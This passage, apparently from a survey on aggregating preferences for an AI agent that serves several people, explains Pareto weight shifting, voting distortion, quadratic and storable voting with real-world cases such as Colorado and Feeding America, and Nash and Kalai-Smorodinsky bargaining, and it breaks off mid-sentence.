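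In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer the second policy, which is in effect a bet on the cake's colour.

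A robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities can't carry out this bet. With equal weights, it splits the cake whatever the colour, because half each scores 20 and a whole cake for one person scores 15. It gives one person the whole cake only if that person's weight is at least 2/3, so no fixed weights make it favour Alice on red and Bob on green. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) points out that the weights in Harsanyi's theorem never change with events.

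Critch and Russell prove that the weights of a Pareto-optimal policy must shift. Before the robot sees the cake, such a policy maximises *w*₁ times Alice's expected utility plus *w*₂ times Bob's, for some starting weights. Alice's expected utility is 0.9 times what she gets if the cake is red plus 0.1 times what she gets if it is green. For Bob the probabilities are reversed. So what the robot does with a red cake affects the total only through

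*w*₁ × 0.9 × (Alice's utility) + *w*₂ × 0.1 × (Bob's utility)

If the starting weights are equal, then after seeing red the robot acts as though Alice counted nine times as much as Bob. Giving her the whole cake scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, and splitting it scores 10.

The system repeats this at every later step, multiplying each principal's weight by the probability that principal had given to what the system then observed. If everyone shares the same beliefs, the ratio of the weights never changes, which gives Harsanyi's fixed weights as a special case. If they don't, small disagreements build up. Suppose one principal expects 60% of days to be busy and the other expects 40%. Each busy day multiplies the ratio of their weights by 1.5, and each quiet day divides it by 1.5. After ten more busy days than quiet ones, the first principal counts about 58 times as much as the second.

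Whether this is attractive depends on how seriously we take their agreement. Alice would prefer the bet to an even split only if the chance of red were above 2/3, and Bob only if it were below 1/3. The bet therefore fails the no-betting test, as the builder's contract did. An outsider who thought both colours equally likely would expect the bet to give Alice and Bob 15 each instead of 20.

The loser may not accept the robot afterwards either. Suppose the cake is green, and Alice can switch the robot off and get something worth 10 on her own. She agreed to the bet when she expected 27 from it, but now it offers her nothing, so she switches the robot off. Because Bob can foresee this, the bet is worth much less to him as well. Critch and Russell acknowledge that the benefits depend on the owners being willing to uphold the deal after the robot has settled their bets. The owners could limit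 how far the weights move, but that can remove the benefit of betting. If neither weight may reach 2/3, the robot always splits the cake and each owner is back to 20.

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) lists more gaps in the theorem. The theorem does not specify the starting weights, and even a machine that serves one principal and ignores the other can be Pareto-optimal. It also ignores what each principal would get without an agreement. Finally, it assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree, whereas in practice one may have information that would change the other's mind.

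Shifting weights would be a poor rule for the house. A resident who wrongly expected the council to approve the lift would lose influence over later decisions, though she would need help with the stairs as much as before. The agent should pool what the residents know and leave their weights alone. Critch considers a harder case, in which two countries could share a powerful AI system or race to build their own. Neither has to share, but a policy with shifting weights might persuade them to if it looks better to both. A country whose predictions prove wrong would lose influence, however, and could go back to building its own system, so the agreement would also need some way to deter countries from leaving.

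## Voting with ballots that show strength

The welfare formulas in the last section use numbers that the agent has already measured and put on one scale. In most votes nobody has such numbers, so the ballot has to show how strong each voter's preferences are. A designer needs to know how much a ranked ballot can lose, and whether a slightly more detailed ballot loses less.

### How much a ranking can lose

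In the house, majority rule picks the terrace, with a total utility of 14, when the lift would give 23. The best option's total is about 1.64 times that of the option picked. Researchers measure the loss by a rule's distortion, the largest such ratio that any utilities compatible with the ballots could produce.

Without some limit on people's utilities, the ratio could be arbitrarily large. If the lift were worth 1,000 to each of the two residents who need it, the ballots would look the same but the ratio would be 143. *Voting with Preference Intensities* (Kahng, Latifian and Shah, 2023) adopts the usual solution, which is to make each person's utilities add up to 1. This assumes that everybody cares equally overall, so the bounds below cover only how unevenly people spread their utility across the options.

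Even then, choosing from rankings can lose a lot of utility. Suppose 900 people rank ten options. Each of the first nine options is the favourite of 100 people, and everyone ranks the tenth second. If the rule picks the tenth option, people may care only about their favourites, so the winner is worth nothing to anyone. If the rule picks one of the other nine, its 100 supporters may value all ten options equally, at 0.1 each, while everybody else splits their utility evenly between their favourite and the tenth option. The winner then has a total utility of 10, and the tenth option has 410.

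Kahng and colleagues explain that under any rule that picks a winner without randomness, distortion grows at least as fast as the square of the number of options. Counting first choices already achieves this rate. Rules that choose partly at random can reduce the growth to the square root of the number of options.

The bounds are much lower in a second version of the theory, where people and options are points in space and the aim is to minimise total distance, as when a town decides where to build a library. *Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities* (Abbaszadeh, Ansarifar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the loss. Two people disagree about sites *a* and *b*, and the rule picks *a*. The first person may be one unit from both sites, while the second lives at *b*, two units from *a*. The total distance is then 3 for *a* and 1 for *b*, a ratio of 3. No rule without randomness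 can guarantee a lower ratio, and a rule published in 2020 guarantees 3 for any number of options.

### Marking the big gaps

Kahng and colleagues study a ballot on which voters rank the options and write ≫ instead of > when they value one option much more than the next. The designer sets the threshold for ≫. In the house, the agent might ask for ≫ whenever a voter values one plan at least twice as much as the next.

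Each terrace supporter would then write terrace > stairlift plan ≫ lift. Each of the other two would write lift ≫ stairlift plan ≫ terrace. In the house next door, where the stairs are only a mild annoyance, the lift is worth 3 and the stairlift plan 2, so those two residents would write lift > stairlift plan ≫ terrace. The ballots in the two houses now differ, whereas plain rankings would have been identical. But a mark only compares one person's options with each other, so a resident who cared a tenth as much about every plan would make the same marks.

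The guarantees improve less than one might hope. If marking is voluntary, the worst-case distortion doesn't improve at all, because it's possible that nobody will use the marks. But Kahng and colleagues prove that when people do use them, for a fixed threshold, a rule that ignores the marks can have higher distortion than one that uses them, by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the number of options. If both rules may use randomness, the factor grows at least in proportion to the square root of that number.

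The designer could instead require voters to mark every big gap, so that a missing mark is informative too. Kahng and colleagues prove that randomized rules still can't do better than square-root growth. For deterministic rules, they leave open whether a well-chosen threshold could reduce the growth from quadratic to linear in the number of options.

Abbaszadeh and colleagues ask the same question about distances. Here a mark means that the nearer option is at most *α* times as far away as the next one. With compulsory marks and *m* options, they prove that no rule without randomness can guarantee a distortion below

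1 + 2 × max(*α*, (1 − *α*^*k*) / (1 + *α*^*k*)), where *k* is *m*/2 rounded down.

At *α* = 1/2 this gives 2 for two options, 2.2 for four, 2.88 for ten and almost exactly 3 for twenty, which is the value for plain rankings. The value rises with the number of options because many small gaps can add up to a large one without any single gap being large enough to be marked.

Abbaszadeh and colleagues' own rule does better than 3 when marks come early in people's rankings. By their formula, at *α* = 1/2 it guarantees 2.5 if everybody's first mark comes no later than their second choice, but only about 2.86 if somebody's first mark comes after their fourth. They argue that early marks are realistic because voters tend to divide options into a few good ones and many bad ones. If they are right, marks are worth having on a long ballot, but they don't test this guess about voters.

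Asking voters for a few numbers as well as a ranking can help more. Abbaszadeh and colleagues cite earlier work showing that distortion grows with the square of the number of options when voters only rank them, but in proportion to the number of options when each voter also answers one numerical question. If the number of questions per voter grows with the square of the logarithm of the number of options, distortion stays below a fixed limit however many options there are. These results assume that voters answer honestly.

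### Free points and limited votes

Score voting asks each person to give every option a number of points, for example from 0 to 10, and picks the option with the highest total. If the residents scored the plans at their true utilities, the lift would beat the terrace by 23 to 14. But as *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) points out, people give up nothing by assigning more points, so the method does not discourage extreme scores. If everyone gives 10 to whichever of the two plans they prefer and 0 to the other, the terrace wins by 30 to 20, the same proportions as in a majority vote.

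A limited supply of votes forces people to choose which issues or options matter most to them. In cumulative voting, each person has a fixed number of votes and may put several on one option. The economist Alessandra Casella proposed storable votes, which apply the same idea to a series of decisions. Someone who saves votes on a minor issue has more to use on a major one. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) contrasts both with "one voter, one vote" systems, which give people no way to signal intensity.

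In a large electorate, the best use of several spare votes is to put them all on one issue. Casella and Sanchez (2017), in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, therefore use a simple version in which everyone casts one ordinary vote on each issue and has one bonus vote to add wherever they like. They also set out a formula for the benefit. Suppose there are four issues and a person's strength of feeling on each is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The average is 0.5, but the strongest of the four averages 0.8, and that is where the bonus vote goes. Compared with deciding everything by coin toss, the expected gain is

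(4 × 0.5 + 0.8) / (5 × 0.5) = 1.12

times the gain from majority voting. The formula assumes that neither side of an issue feels more strongly on average, and that voters' feelings are independent of each other.

A bonus vote can identify a person's top issue but not how far ahead it is. Quadratic voting aims to measure that too.

### Why the price is quadratic

In quadratic voting, a voter uses *v*² credits to cast *v* votes on an issue, so one vote takes 1 credit, two take 4 and three take 9. In the original version, voters pay with money instead of credits.

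To see why the price takes this form, suppose a resident gains *s* units of utility if her side wins, and each vote she buys raises its chance of winning by *q*. Let *λ* be the utility of one unit of money to her, as before. If she buys *v* votes, her expected net gain is

*q* × *s* × *v* − *λ* × *v*²

The next sliver of a vote brings her *qs* and costs her 2*λv*. She stops buying when these are equal, at

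*v* = *qs* / (2*λ*)

So if *q* and *λ* are the same for everyone, each person's votes are proportional to their stake, and the side with the larger total stake wins. In the choice between the terrace and the lift, we can pick the unit of money so that a stake of 3 buys 3 votes. The terrace gets 3 × 3 = 9 votes and the lift gets 2 × 9 = 18, so the lift wins.

No other kind of price does this. If every vote cost the same, anyone with a stake above a certain level would buy as many as they could afford, and everyone else would buy none. If *v* votes cost *v*⁴, the price would rise so steeply that the number of votes people bought would grow only with the cube root of their stake, and the terrace would win by about 4.33 to 4.16.

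The result depends on *λ* being the same for everyone. Suppose the three terrace supporters are richer and feel the loss of each unit of money a third as much as the other voters do. Each then buys 9 votes instead of 3, and the terrace wins by 27 to 18. Charging the square of the number of votes makes it expensive for one rich person to dominate, but it doesn't correct for wealth, which inflates votes just as it inflates willingness to pay.

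It also depends on *q* being equal. Steven Lalley and Glen Weyl, in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (2014), show that this assumption is false when voters respond optimally to one another, but they also prove that the resulting inefficiency disappears as the electorate grows. That proof helps little in a group of five housemates, where a terrace supporter who knows the lift is 9 votes ahead has no reason to buy 3 votes.

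### Replacing money with credits

To remove the effect of wealth, the agent could give each resident 100 credits that are worthless outside the vote. But credits can show how strongly residents feel only if they have something else to spend them on. If the only issue is terrace or lift, everyone spends all 100 credits on 10 votes, and the terrace wins 30 to 20.

Suppose the residents also vote on whether to allow weeknight parties. Each terrace supporter favors allowing them by 4 units, and the other two residents have no preference. The table shows what happens if everyone assumes a vote is equally likely to change the result on either issue.

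| Ballot | Terrace | Lift | For parties | Against parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per issue | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| One vote per issue and a bonus vote | 3 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 100 cumulative votes each | 0 | 200 | 300 | 0 |
| 100 quadratic credits each | 18 | 20 | 24 | 0 |

With quadratic credits, people again cast votes in proportion to their stakes. A terrace supporter's stakes are 3 and 4, so she casts 6 votes for the terrace and 8 for parties, which uses 36 + 64 = 100 credits. With cumulative votes, she puts all her votes on parties because 4 is more than 3, so the ballots don't show that she cares almost as much about the terrace.

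However, the lift could lose if the other three voted strategically. Nobody opposes the parties, so each of the three could spend one credit on them and the other 99 on the terrace. They would then win both votes, with the terrace beating the lift by about 29.8 to 20. This is less of a problem when people can't predict which votes will be close.

A deeper limitation is that equal credits treat everyone as caring equally overall. If the two residents who need the lift also opposed parties by 12 units each, their stakes would be 9 and 12, three times the others' 3 and 4. They would still cast the same 6 and 8 votes as the others and lose on both issues, although they would have more at stake on each. Casella and Sanchez give the general formula: a person's votes on an issue are proportional to their stake divided by the square root of the sum of all their squared stakes. The option with the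 highest total utility wins if that square root is about the same for everyone, which is more plausible when there are many unrelated issues. Credits are therefore another way to put preferences on a common scale, and that scale depends on which issues are included.

### Four California propositions

Casella and Sanchez tested both systems on real political questions. In May 2016 they recruited 647 Californians through an online work platform and asked how they would vote on four propositions then being prepared for the state ballot. The propositions concerned bilingual education, reporting undocumented immigrants, teachers' tenure and public votes on large bond issues. Each person also divided 100 points among the propositions according to their importance.

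After data cleaning, the sample included 306 people who received a bonus vote and 313 who used a simplified form of quadratic voting. The quadratic voting group chose between four votes with a weight of 1, three with a weight of 1.2, two with a weight of 1.5, or a single vote with a weight of 2. To give people a reason to choose carefully, the researchers promised that for each proposition that passed, they would give $250 to an organisation supporting it.

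Neither system changed any of the four results. The closest was the immigration proposition, which failed by 124.6 to 124.4 under quadratic voting. Four results provide little evidence about a voting system, so Casella and Sanchez drew 10,000 new electorates at random from each group of respondents. They measured welfare by adding the points of the people on the winning side of each proposition, and set the welfare from random decisions at 0% and the highest possible welfare at 100%.

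The table shows what happened when they pooled the two groups and simulated how people would vote, averaged over three models of voters' behaviour.

| | Majority voting | Bonus vote | Quadratic voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the possible welfare gain achieved | 89% | 94% | 97% |
| Electorates in which a minority won at least once | – | 18% | 34% |
| Of those, electorates in which total welfare fell | – | 14% | 13% |

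The differences in average welfare weren't statistically significant. The systems also did worse at picking out deserving minorities when the simulated voters kept the real respondents' choices. With those choices, welfare fell in 28% of the electorates where a minority won under the bonus vote, and in 36% under quadratic voting. One reason may be that people concentrated their votes too much. In the quadratic group, 40% chose the single heavy vote, though it was the best choice in theory for only 24%.

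Since everybody had 100 points, the welfare measure rests on the same assumption as the credits, that people care equally overall. The study therefore supports the modest claim that these ballots help people win on the issues they consider most important.

Earlier work on storable votes supports the same conclusion. *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes* (Casella, Gelman and Palfrey) found in laboratory experiments that people cast more votes when they cared more. They didn't follow the theoretically optimal strategy, but the results were almost as efficient as if they had. *Protecting Minorities in Binary Elections* (Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues, 2008) reported simulations based on survey responses. When minorities felt especially strongly, the bonus vote let them win at least one contest 15 to 30% of the time, and total welfare then rose in 85 to 95% of cases.

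### Colorado's spending bills

Democrats in the Colorado House of Representatives used quadratic voting in 2019 to help decide which bills to fund. According to The Colorado Sun (2019), the legislature had about $40 million to spend and more than 100 bills waiting for money, at a total cost of over $120 million. The year before, each House Democrat had cast one vote for each of 15 bills. This left many bills with similar totals, which Chris Hansen, who organised the 2019 vote, called a "big blob".

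The quadratic vote produced a clearer ranking, with a bill on equal pay for women at the top. KUNC's *Colorado Democrats defend use of secret ballots at the Capitol* (2023) reported that each lawmaker had 99 credits in a later round. That is enough for nine votes on one bill, four on another and one each on two more.

It is hard to say whether the method improved the decisions. Party leaders still decided which bills got money, and Hansen said they would undoubtedly have funded many of them under any procedure. Some major bills ranked low, including one to legalise sports betting. Hansen thought lawmakers hadn't wanted to waste votes on bills that were going to pass anyway, so a low total can indicate confidence that a bill will pass instead of indifference to it. Senate Democrats simply ranked their favourite bills that year, and one of their budget leaders thought this had led to a similar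 outcome with less trouble.

The method spread anyway. RadicalxChange, the non-profit that ran the software, reports in *Plural Voting in the Colorado State Legislature* that Senate Democrats, some Republicans and several state agencies used the method up to 2023.

A lawsuit then challenged the secrecy of the ballots. RadicalxChange had given lawmakers only the totals and destroyed the individual score sheets, so voters couldn't find out who had ranked a bill low. The judge in Denver District Court's *Order re* (2024) called quadratic voting "a useful tool" and lawful in itself, but found that these secret votes fell under the state's open meetings law. Roberts reported in *Lawmakers’ use of anonymous ‘quadratic voting’ system violates Colorado’s open meetings law* that the ruling barred lawmakers from using the system without full transparency.

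Goodland (2024) reported in *The votes are in and here’s what Colorado lawmakers want to spend* that the Democrats replaced the quadratic voting system. KUNC's *Colorado Democrats eliminate secrecy from bill ranking survey and reveal spending priorities* (2024) describes the new system as an optional online survey in which lawmakers listed their top bills in three categories under their own names. The Democrats could instead have kept the quadratic ballots and published them.

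### Food banks with their own currency

The longest-running evidence on artificial currencies comes from Feeding America, a non-profit that distributes donated food to about 200 regional food banks in the United States. Prendergast, who helped to design the currency system, explains in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (2017) that until 2005 food banks waited in a queue, with those that had received least relative to local need at the front. Feeding America didn't know what each food bank had in stock, so it might offer the Idaho Food Bank potatoes when the food bank's warehouse was full of them.

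Since 2005, food banks have bid for truckloads of food in a currency called shares. Feeding America hands out shares according to need, measured roughly by the number of poor people in each area. Twice a day, food banks submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder for each truckload pays what it bid. At midnight, the system redistributes the spent shares, again according to need. Small food banks can borrow shares and bid jointly. A food bank can also bid a negative amount, receiving shares for taking unwanted food.

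The prices revealed preferences that nobody at the centre had known. A pound of cereal cost as much as 49 pounds of fresh produce, because many food banks already had more produce than they could use. Food banks with plenty of stock bought less food overall but more of the scarce kinds, or saved their shares. Those with little stock got 66% more of the cheaper food and 10% more of the expensive food than under the old system.

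Prendergast estimated in *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (2022) that the gain from reallocating food is 21% of its value, or $115 million a year. Altmann used a different method and estimated a benefit equal to receiving 32.7% more food, but most of that came from allocating many loads at once instead of one at a time, so bidding doesn't account for all of it. The auctions were still running in November 2025, according to Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food* (2025).

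Prendergast gives two reasons why the currency works. Over a million pounds of food arrive every day, so a food bank that saves its shares soon finds something worth buying. The food banks also expect to take part indefinitely. The house has neither advantage, since it may fund only one project every few years and tenants move out.

Feeding America's system also differs from the house's vote because only one food bank gets each truckload, and the winner pays for it, whereas all five residents have to live with the lift or the terrace. Its success shows that people will use an artificial currency to express intensity, but it isn't evidence that a quadratic price works for shared decisions. Basing budgets on need may transfer better. The house could do this by giving extra credits to residents who struggle with the stairs.

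### Collusion

Quadratic pricing relies on the assumption that people buy votes separately. When votes are bought with money, a terrace supporter who acts alone considers only her own stake of 3. If all three act as a team, each considers the team's stake of 9 and buys 9 votes. The terrace then gets 27 votes and beats the lift's 18, even though nobody's wealth or preferences have changed. If the two lift supporters also form a team, each buys 18 votes and the lift wins by 36 to 27. The result is wrong only when one side is better organised, which happens fairly often.

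Fake identities have a similar effect. One person needs 81 credits to cast nine votes from a single account, but only 27 credits to cast three votes from each of three accounts. Any quadratic vote therefore needs a reliable check that each account belongs to a different person.

Some economists hoped that trading votes would help intense minorities by letting people swap votes they didn't care about for ones they did. Casella and Sanchez summarise results showing that trades can harm people who aren't part of them, and that in a large electorate, a competitive market in votes followed by majority voting leaves people worse off on the whole than voting without a market.

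Secret ballots make collusion harder, because members of a team can't prove that they kept their side of the deal. Secrecy suits a house or a public consultation. Elected representatives owe the public an account of their votes, as the Colorado ruling made clear, so they may have to accept a greater risk of collusion.

### Control of the agenda

Whoever writes the list of issues can add one that forces the other side to spend credits on it. In the earlier vote, the lift beat the terrace by 20 to 18. Suppose a terrace supporter now adds a proposal to ban mobility scooters from the hall, which would harm each of the two residents who struggle with the stairs by 12 units. Each now has a stake of 9 in the lift and 12 in the ban, so they cut their votes for the lift from 10 each to 6 and spend the rest of their credits on opposing the ban. Nobody votes for the ban and it fails, but the terrace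 wins by 18 to 12.

A separate budget of credits for each topic would prevent this, but a budget that covered only the terrace and the lift would bring back the 3 to 2 result. The house could require several residents to support a proposal before it goes on the list, or charge credits for adding one. *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice* (2020) suggests letting voters set the agenda by using quadratic voting to choose perhaps ten broad topics.

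### Low participation

A ballot can't measure how strongly someone feels if they don't fill it in. Some people don't vote because they don't care, but others are busy, ill or confused. Casella and Sanchez note that the result is biased if the difficulty of voting is related to what people want. For example, if a vote on installing a lift is held upstairs, the proposal will lose the votes of people who can't climb the stairs.

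Quadratic voting can make participation harder, because people have to consider every issue before they can divide their credits sensibly. *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice* concludes that quadratic voting doesn't solve the problem of asking people to vote on too many things, and suggests combining it with delegation, in which people pass their votes to someone they trust. Cardano, a blockchain whose users vote on technical changes and spending, already has such delegates.

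Delegates also need a reason to do the work. In *Rewarding Informed Voting in PoS Governance*, Beccuti and Schneider (2026) study how to pay delegates who care only about their pay and the effort of evaluating a proposal. Dividing a reward in proportion to voting weight gives these delegates no reason to vote as they believe. Paying only those on a large enough winning side can give them one, but it can also lead them to vote for whatever they expect the others to choose. A fixed budget limits the accuracy of a large committee because each member's share is small.

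Turnout could also determine who decides. In *Cloud Voting* (Gersbach and Kolleck, 2026), a panel of citizens has the final say when enough of them take part, and parliament decides otherwise. This can raise welfare in the model because high turnout may be a sign that the issue matters. But when parliament is moderately biased, the best rule may switch authority between the panel and parliament more than once as turnout rises, which would be hard to explain to voters.

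## Bargaining when people bring unequal power

Unlike the losers of a vote, a party to a bargain can refuse the outcome if they would do better without an agreement. The result therefore depends on each party's fallback as well as their preferences. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a bargaining formula that would suit the house agent in one respect, because it doesn't require a common scale for the residents' utilities.

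### Nash's solution

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who can gain from working together in more than one way. They can agree on a lottery between outcomes as well as on a single outcome, and each has utilities of von Neumann and Morgenstern's kind. Nash looked for a rule that meets four conditions:

- Pareto optimality: the rule never picks an outcome if another would be better for both people.
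- Symmetry: if the two people are in interchangeable positions, they gain equally.
- Scale invariance: changing the zero or unit of one person's utilities doesn't change the outcome.
- Contraction independence: if some of the outcomes that the rule didn't pick become unavailable, it still picks the same one.

He proved that only one rule meets all four. It picks the outcome with the highest Nash product, the product of everyone's gains over the fallback. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, gives the version for any number of people. If person *i* gets *u*ᵢ from an agreement and *d*ᵢ without one, the score is

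(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂) × … × (*u*ₙ − *d*ₙ)

and the rule considers only agreements that leave nobody below their fallback.

Suppose the residents build nothing if they disagree, and that outcome is worth 0 to each of them. The terrace then scores 4 × 4 × 4 × 1 × 1 = 64, and the lift scores 1 × 1 × 1 × 10 × 10 = 100. The stairlift plan, which is the compromise, wins with 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 5 = 675.

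Multiplying the three terrace supporters' utilities by ten made the terrace win under the utilitarian sum. When options are ranked by the product of gains, the same change multiplies all three products by 1,000, so the stairlift plan still wins. The ranking depends only on the proportions by which gains change, and these are the same in any unit. For example, replacing the stairlift plan with the lift would double two people's gains, which multiplies the product by 4, but cut three people's gains to a third, which divides it by 27.

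Nash's proof uses the freedom to choose units. We can rescale both people's utilities so that the outcome with the highest product of gains gives each person a gain of 1. No available outcome can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because a lottery with a small chance of that outcome, and otherwise a gain of 1 each, would have a product above 1. We can therefore add imaginary outcomes to make the set symmetric while keeping every total at 2 or less. The rule must pick a gain of 1 each from this larger set, because of symmetry and Pareto optimality. It must still pick that outcome when we remove the imaginary ones, because of contraction independence.

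In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter without money. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product of their gains is 60. Bill values the ball at 2 and Jack values it at 1, so if Bill kept it, the total gain would rise from 17 to 18, but the product would fall to 14 × 4 = 56.

Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out the Nash product, because the product violates his independence condition. How the group ranks the terrace and the lift depends on a third outcome, the fallback. Adding plans is still less of a problem than it was under the normalisation recipes. The drum room, which changed the winner under all three recipes, has no effect here because the terrace supporters would refuse it.

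The disadvantage is that how much a person cares overall doesn't affect which plan wins. If the two residents who struggle with the stairs cared a tenth as much about every plan, all three products would be 100 times smaller and the stairlift plan would still win. Nash's method avoids comparing people's units by treating a doubling of anyone's gain as equally important, which is itself a view about fairness.

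Some people will like that view because it stops extreme preferences from dominating. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) lists such domination, which it calls fanaticism, among the drawbacks of the utilitarian sum. For example, the wine cellar won under the sum although it was worth 100 to a sixth resident and nothing to anyone else. Under the Nash product, every plan scores 0 because each leaves somebody with no gain, so they tie. A lottery between the cellar and the stairlift plan solves this. If the cellar is chosen with probability *q*, the product is 100*q* × 675(1 − *q*)⁵, which is highest when *q* is 1/6. The sixth resident would get the same one-in-six chance of the cellar if it were worth 1 instead of 100.

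### Kalai and Smorodinsky's alternative

Contraction independence is the most controversial of Nash's conditions. Suppose the builder offers to add a garden bench to the lift, which raises the lift's value to each terrace supporter from 1 to 1.9. The product of everyone's gains from the lift rises from 100 to 686, so the lift now beats the stairlift plan. Each terrace supporter's gain drops from 3 to 1.9, although the only change was to make one option better for them.

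In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) proved that there is also a single solution for two people if monotonicity replaces contraction independence and Nash's other three conditions are kept. Monotonicity means that adding options can't make one person worse off if the other person's best possible outcome stays the same.

Their solution measures each person's gain as a share of the most that person could gain from any agreement the others would accept. It then makes the lowest share as high as possible. In the house, each terrace supporter could gain at most 4, and each of the other two could gain at most 10.

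| Plan | Share for each of the three | Share for each of the two | Lowest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrace | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Lift | 25% | 100% | 25% |
| Stairlift with small terrace | 75% | 50% | 50% |

The stairlift plan wins again. With the bench, the lift's lowest share rises only to 47.5%, so the stairlift plan keeps its place.

But these shares depend on each person's best option on the list, as range normalisation does. If the residents allow lotteries, Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution gives the lift a 25% chance and the stairlift plan 75%, which gives everybody 62.5% of their maximum. If the terrace then becomes unavailable, the lift's chance rises to 43%, even though the terrace had no chance of being chosen. The three lose out because their maximum falls to 3.

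### Weights

Nash's symmetry condition stands for equal bargaining skill. Kıbrıs explains that without it, the other three conditions allow a whole family of rules, in which each person's gain is raised to a power *p*ᵢ:

(*u*₁ − *d*₁)^*p*₁ × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)^*p*₂ × … × (*u*ₙ − *d*ₙ)^*p*ₙ

The exponents are bargaining weights. If the two residents who struggle with the stairs each have weight 3 and everyone else has weight 1, the lift scores 10⁶ = 1,000,000 and the stairlift plan scores 3³ × 5⁶ = 421,875, so the lift wins. If instead the three terrace supporters each have weight 4 and everyone else has weight 1, the terrace beats the stairlift plan by about 16.8 million to 13.3 million.

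A group can choose weights for ethical reasons. The two residents have three times as much at stake as the others in the choice between the terrace and the lift, so a group that wants power to be proportional to stakes might well give them a weight of 3. But that requires comparing gains between people, which the Nash product was supposed to make unnecessary.

Developers also use such weights for purely practical reasons. *Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game* (Shamsian, Navon and colleagues, 2023) treats the tasks a neural network is learning as parties bargaining over each change to the network. The method learns to give more weight to tasks that help with the main one.

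In real negotiations, weights may simply reflect who loses less by waiting. Nash hoped to support his formula with a model of the negotiation itself, and he set out this approach in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950). The best-known model of this kind is Ariel Rubinstein's, from 1982. Two people take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money, and each refusal causes a delay that makes the money worth less to them. If both are equally patient and lose very little from a delay, they end up close to Nash's solution.

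The less patient person gets less. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes the process as turning patience into bargaining power. Suppose a terrace supporter loses 10% of the value with each delay, while a resident who can't reach the bathroom loses 20%. If the terrace supporter makes the first offer, she gets (1 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.9 × 0.8), or 71% of the money. She still gets 64% if the other resident goes first. The other resident's urgent need weakens her position here, although it would give her more power in a vote weighted by stakes.

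### Changing the fallback

The table shows the Nash products for four different fallbacks, with equal weights. The residents want the same things in every row.

| What happens without an agreement | Terrace | Lift | Stairlift with small terrace | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The house builds nothing (0 for everyone) | 64 | 100 | 675 | Stairlift plan |
| The two who struggle with the stairs move out and get 4 each | Unacceptable | 36 | 27 | Lift |
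| The three terrace supporters move out and get 2.5 each | 3.4 | Unacceptable | 3.1 | Terrace |
| The three play drums every night, which costs the other two 10 each | 7,744 | 400 | 6,075 | Terrace |

In the second row, the two residents would refuse the terrace because it is worth 1 to them and moving out is worth 4. The stairlift plan would improve on moving out by only 1, whereas the lift would improve on it by 6. Their ability to leave therefore gets them the lift. In the last row, the terrace supporters get the terrace without playing any music, because their threat to do so makes even the terrace a large gain for the other two.

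Nash's original model excluded such threats by assuming that neither person could affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. Kıbrıs also assumes that anybody can bring about the fallback by refusing to agree. House rules may instead call for a majority vote whenever talks fail, which would make the terrace the fallback. The three supporters would then have no reason to accept anything else, since they can't do better than 4.

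Caution also weakens a person's bargaining position. Kıbrıs describes a general result that the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both favour a bargainer whose opponent becomes more risk-averse. In the second row, for example, the two residents might dislike gambling with their mobility so much that their answers about gambles put the stairlift plan at 8 instead of 5. The stairlift plan would then beat the lift by 432 to 36, and the residents would lose the lift because they were afraid of ending up with something worse.

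### When lotteries are possible

The results in the table assume that the group picks one plan outright. If the two residents can move out and the group may also use a lottery, neither the lift nor the stairlift plan is the best agreement. Suppose the lift has a chance *p* and the stairlift plan has the rest. Each terrace supporter expects a gain of 3 − 2*p*, and each of the other two expects 1 + 5*p*. The product is

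(3 − 2*p*)³ × (1 + 5*p*)²

which is highest at *p* = 0.48, where it is about 98.

The next table compares the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions with the egalitarian solution. Unlike the other two, the egalitarian solution needs a common scale, because it applies maximin to gains over the fallback.

| Solution, with lotteries allowed | Fallback of 0 for everyone | The two could move out and get 4 each |
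|---|---|---|
| Nash | Stairlift plan for certain | Lift 48%, stairlift plan 52% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Lift 25%, stairlift plan 75% | Lift 52%, stairlift plan 48% |
| Egalitarian | Terrace 40%, stairlift plan 60% | Lift 29%, stairlift plan 71% |

With Nash's solution, the group prefers the lottery (98) to either plan it could lead to (36 and 27). This conflicts with Harsanyi's assumption that a group should treat risk as a consistent individual would, since such a person never prefers a lottery to all of its prizes. Peitler and Schlag likewise find that neither Nash's solution nor Kalai and Smorodinsky's is consistent with their own condition for a rational group. People who agree with Diamond about tossing a coin for the bedroom won't mind this preference for the lottery, because it gives both sides a fair chance. The residents would have to promise to accept the result, but they would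 all prefer either plan to breaking off the talks.

### Budgets as exponents

Bargaining weights also appear in the theory of markets. Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale showed in 1959 that a certain kind of market maximises a weighted Nash product. As Xu, Yang and Villa-Renteria (2021), in *Matching Markets*, explain, each buyer in this market has a fixed budget with no other use, sellers can divide the goods into any quantities, and prices adjust until buyers have bought everything. If the buyers have budgets *B*₁, *B*₂ and so on, the market reaches the division of goods that maximises

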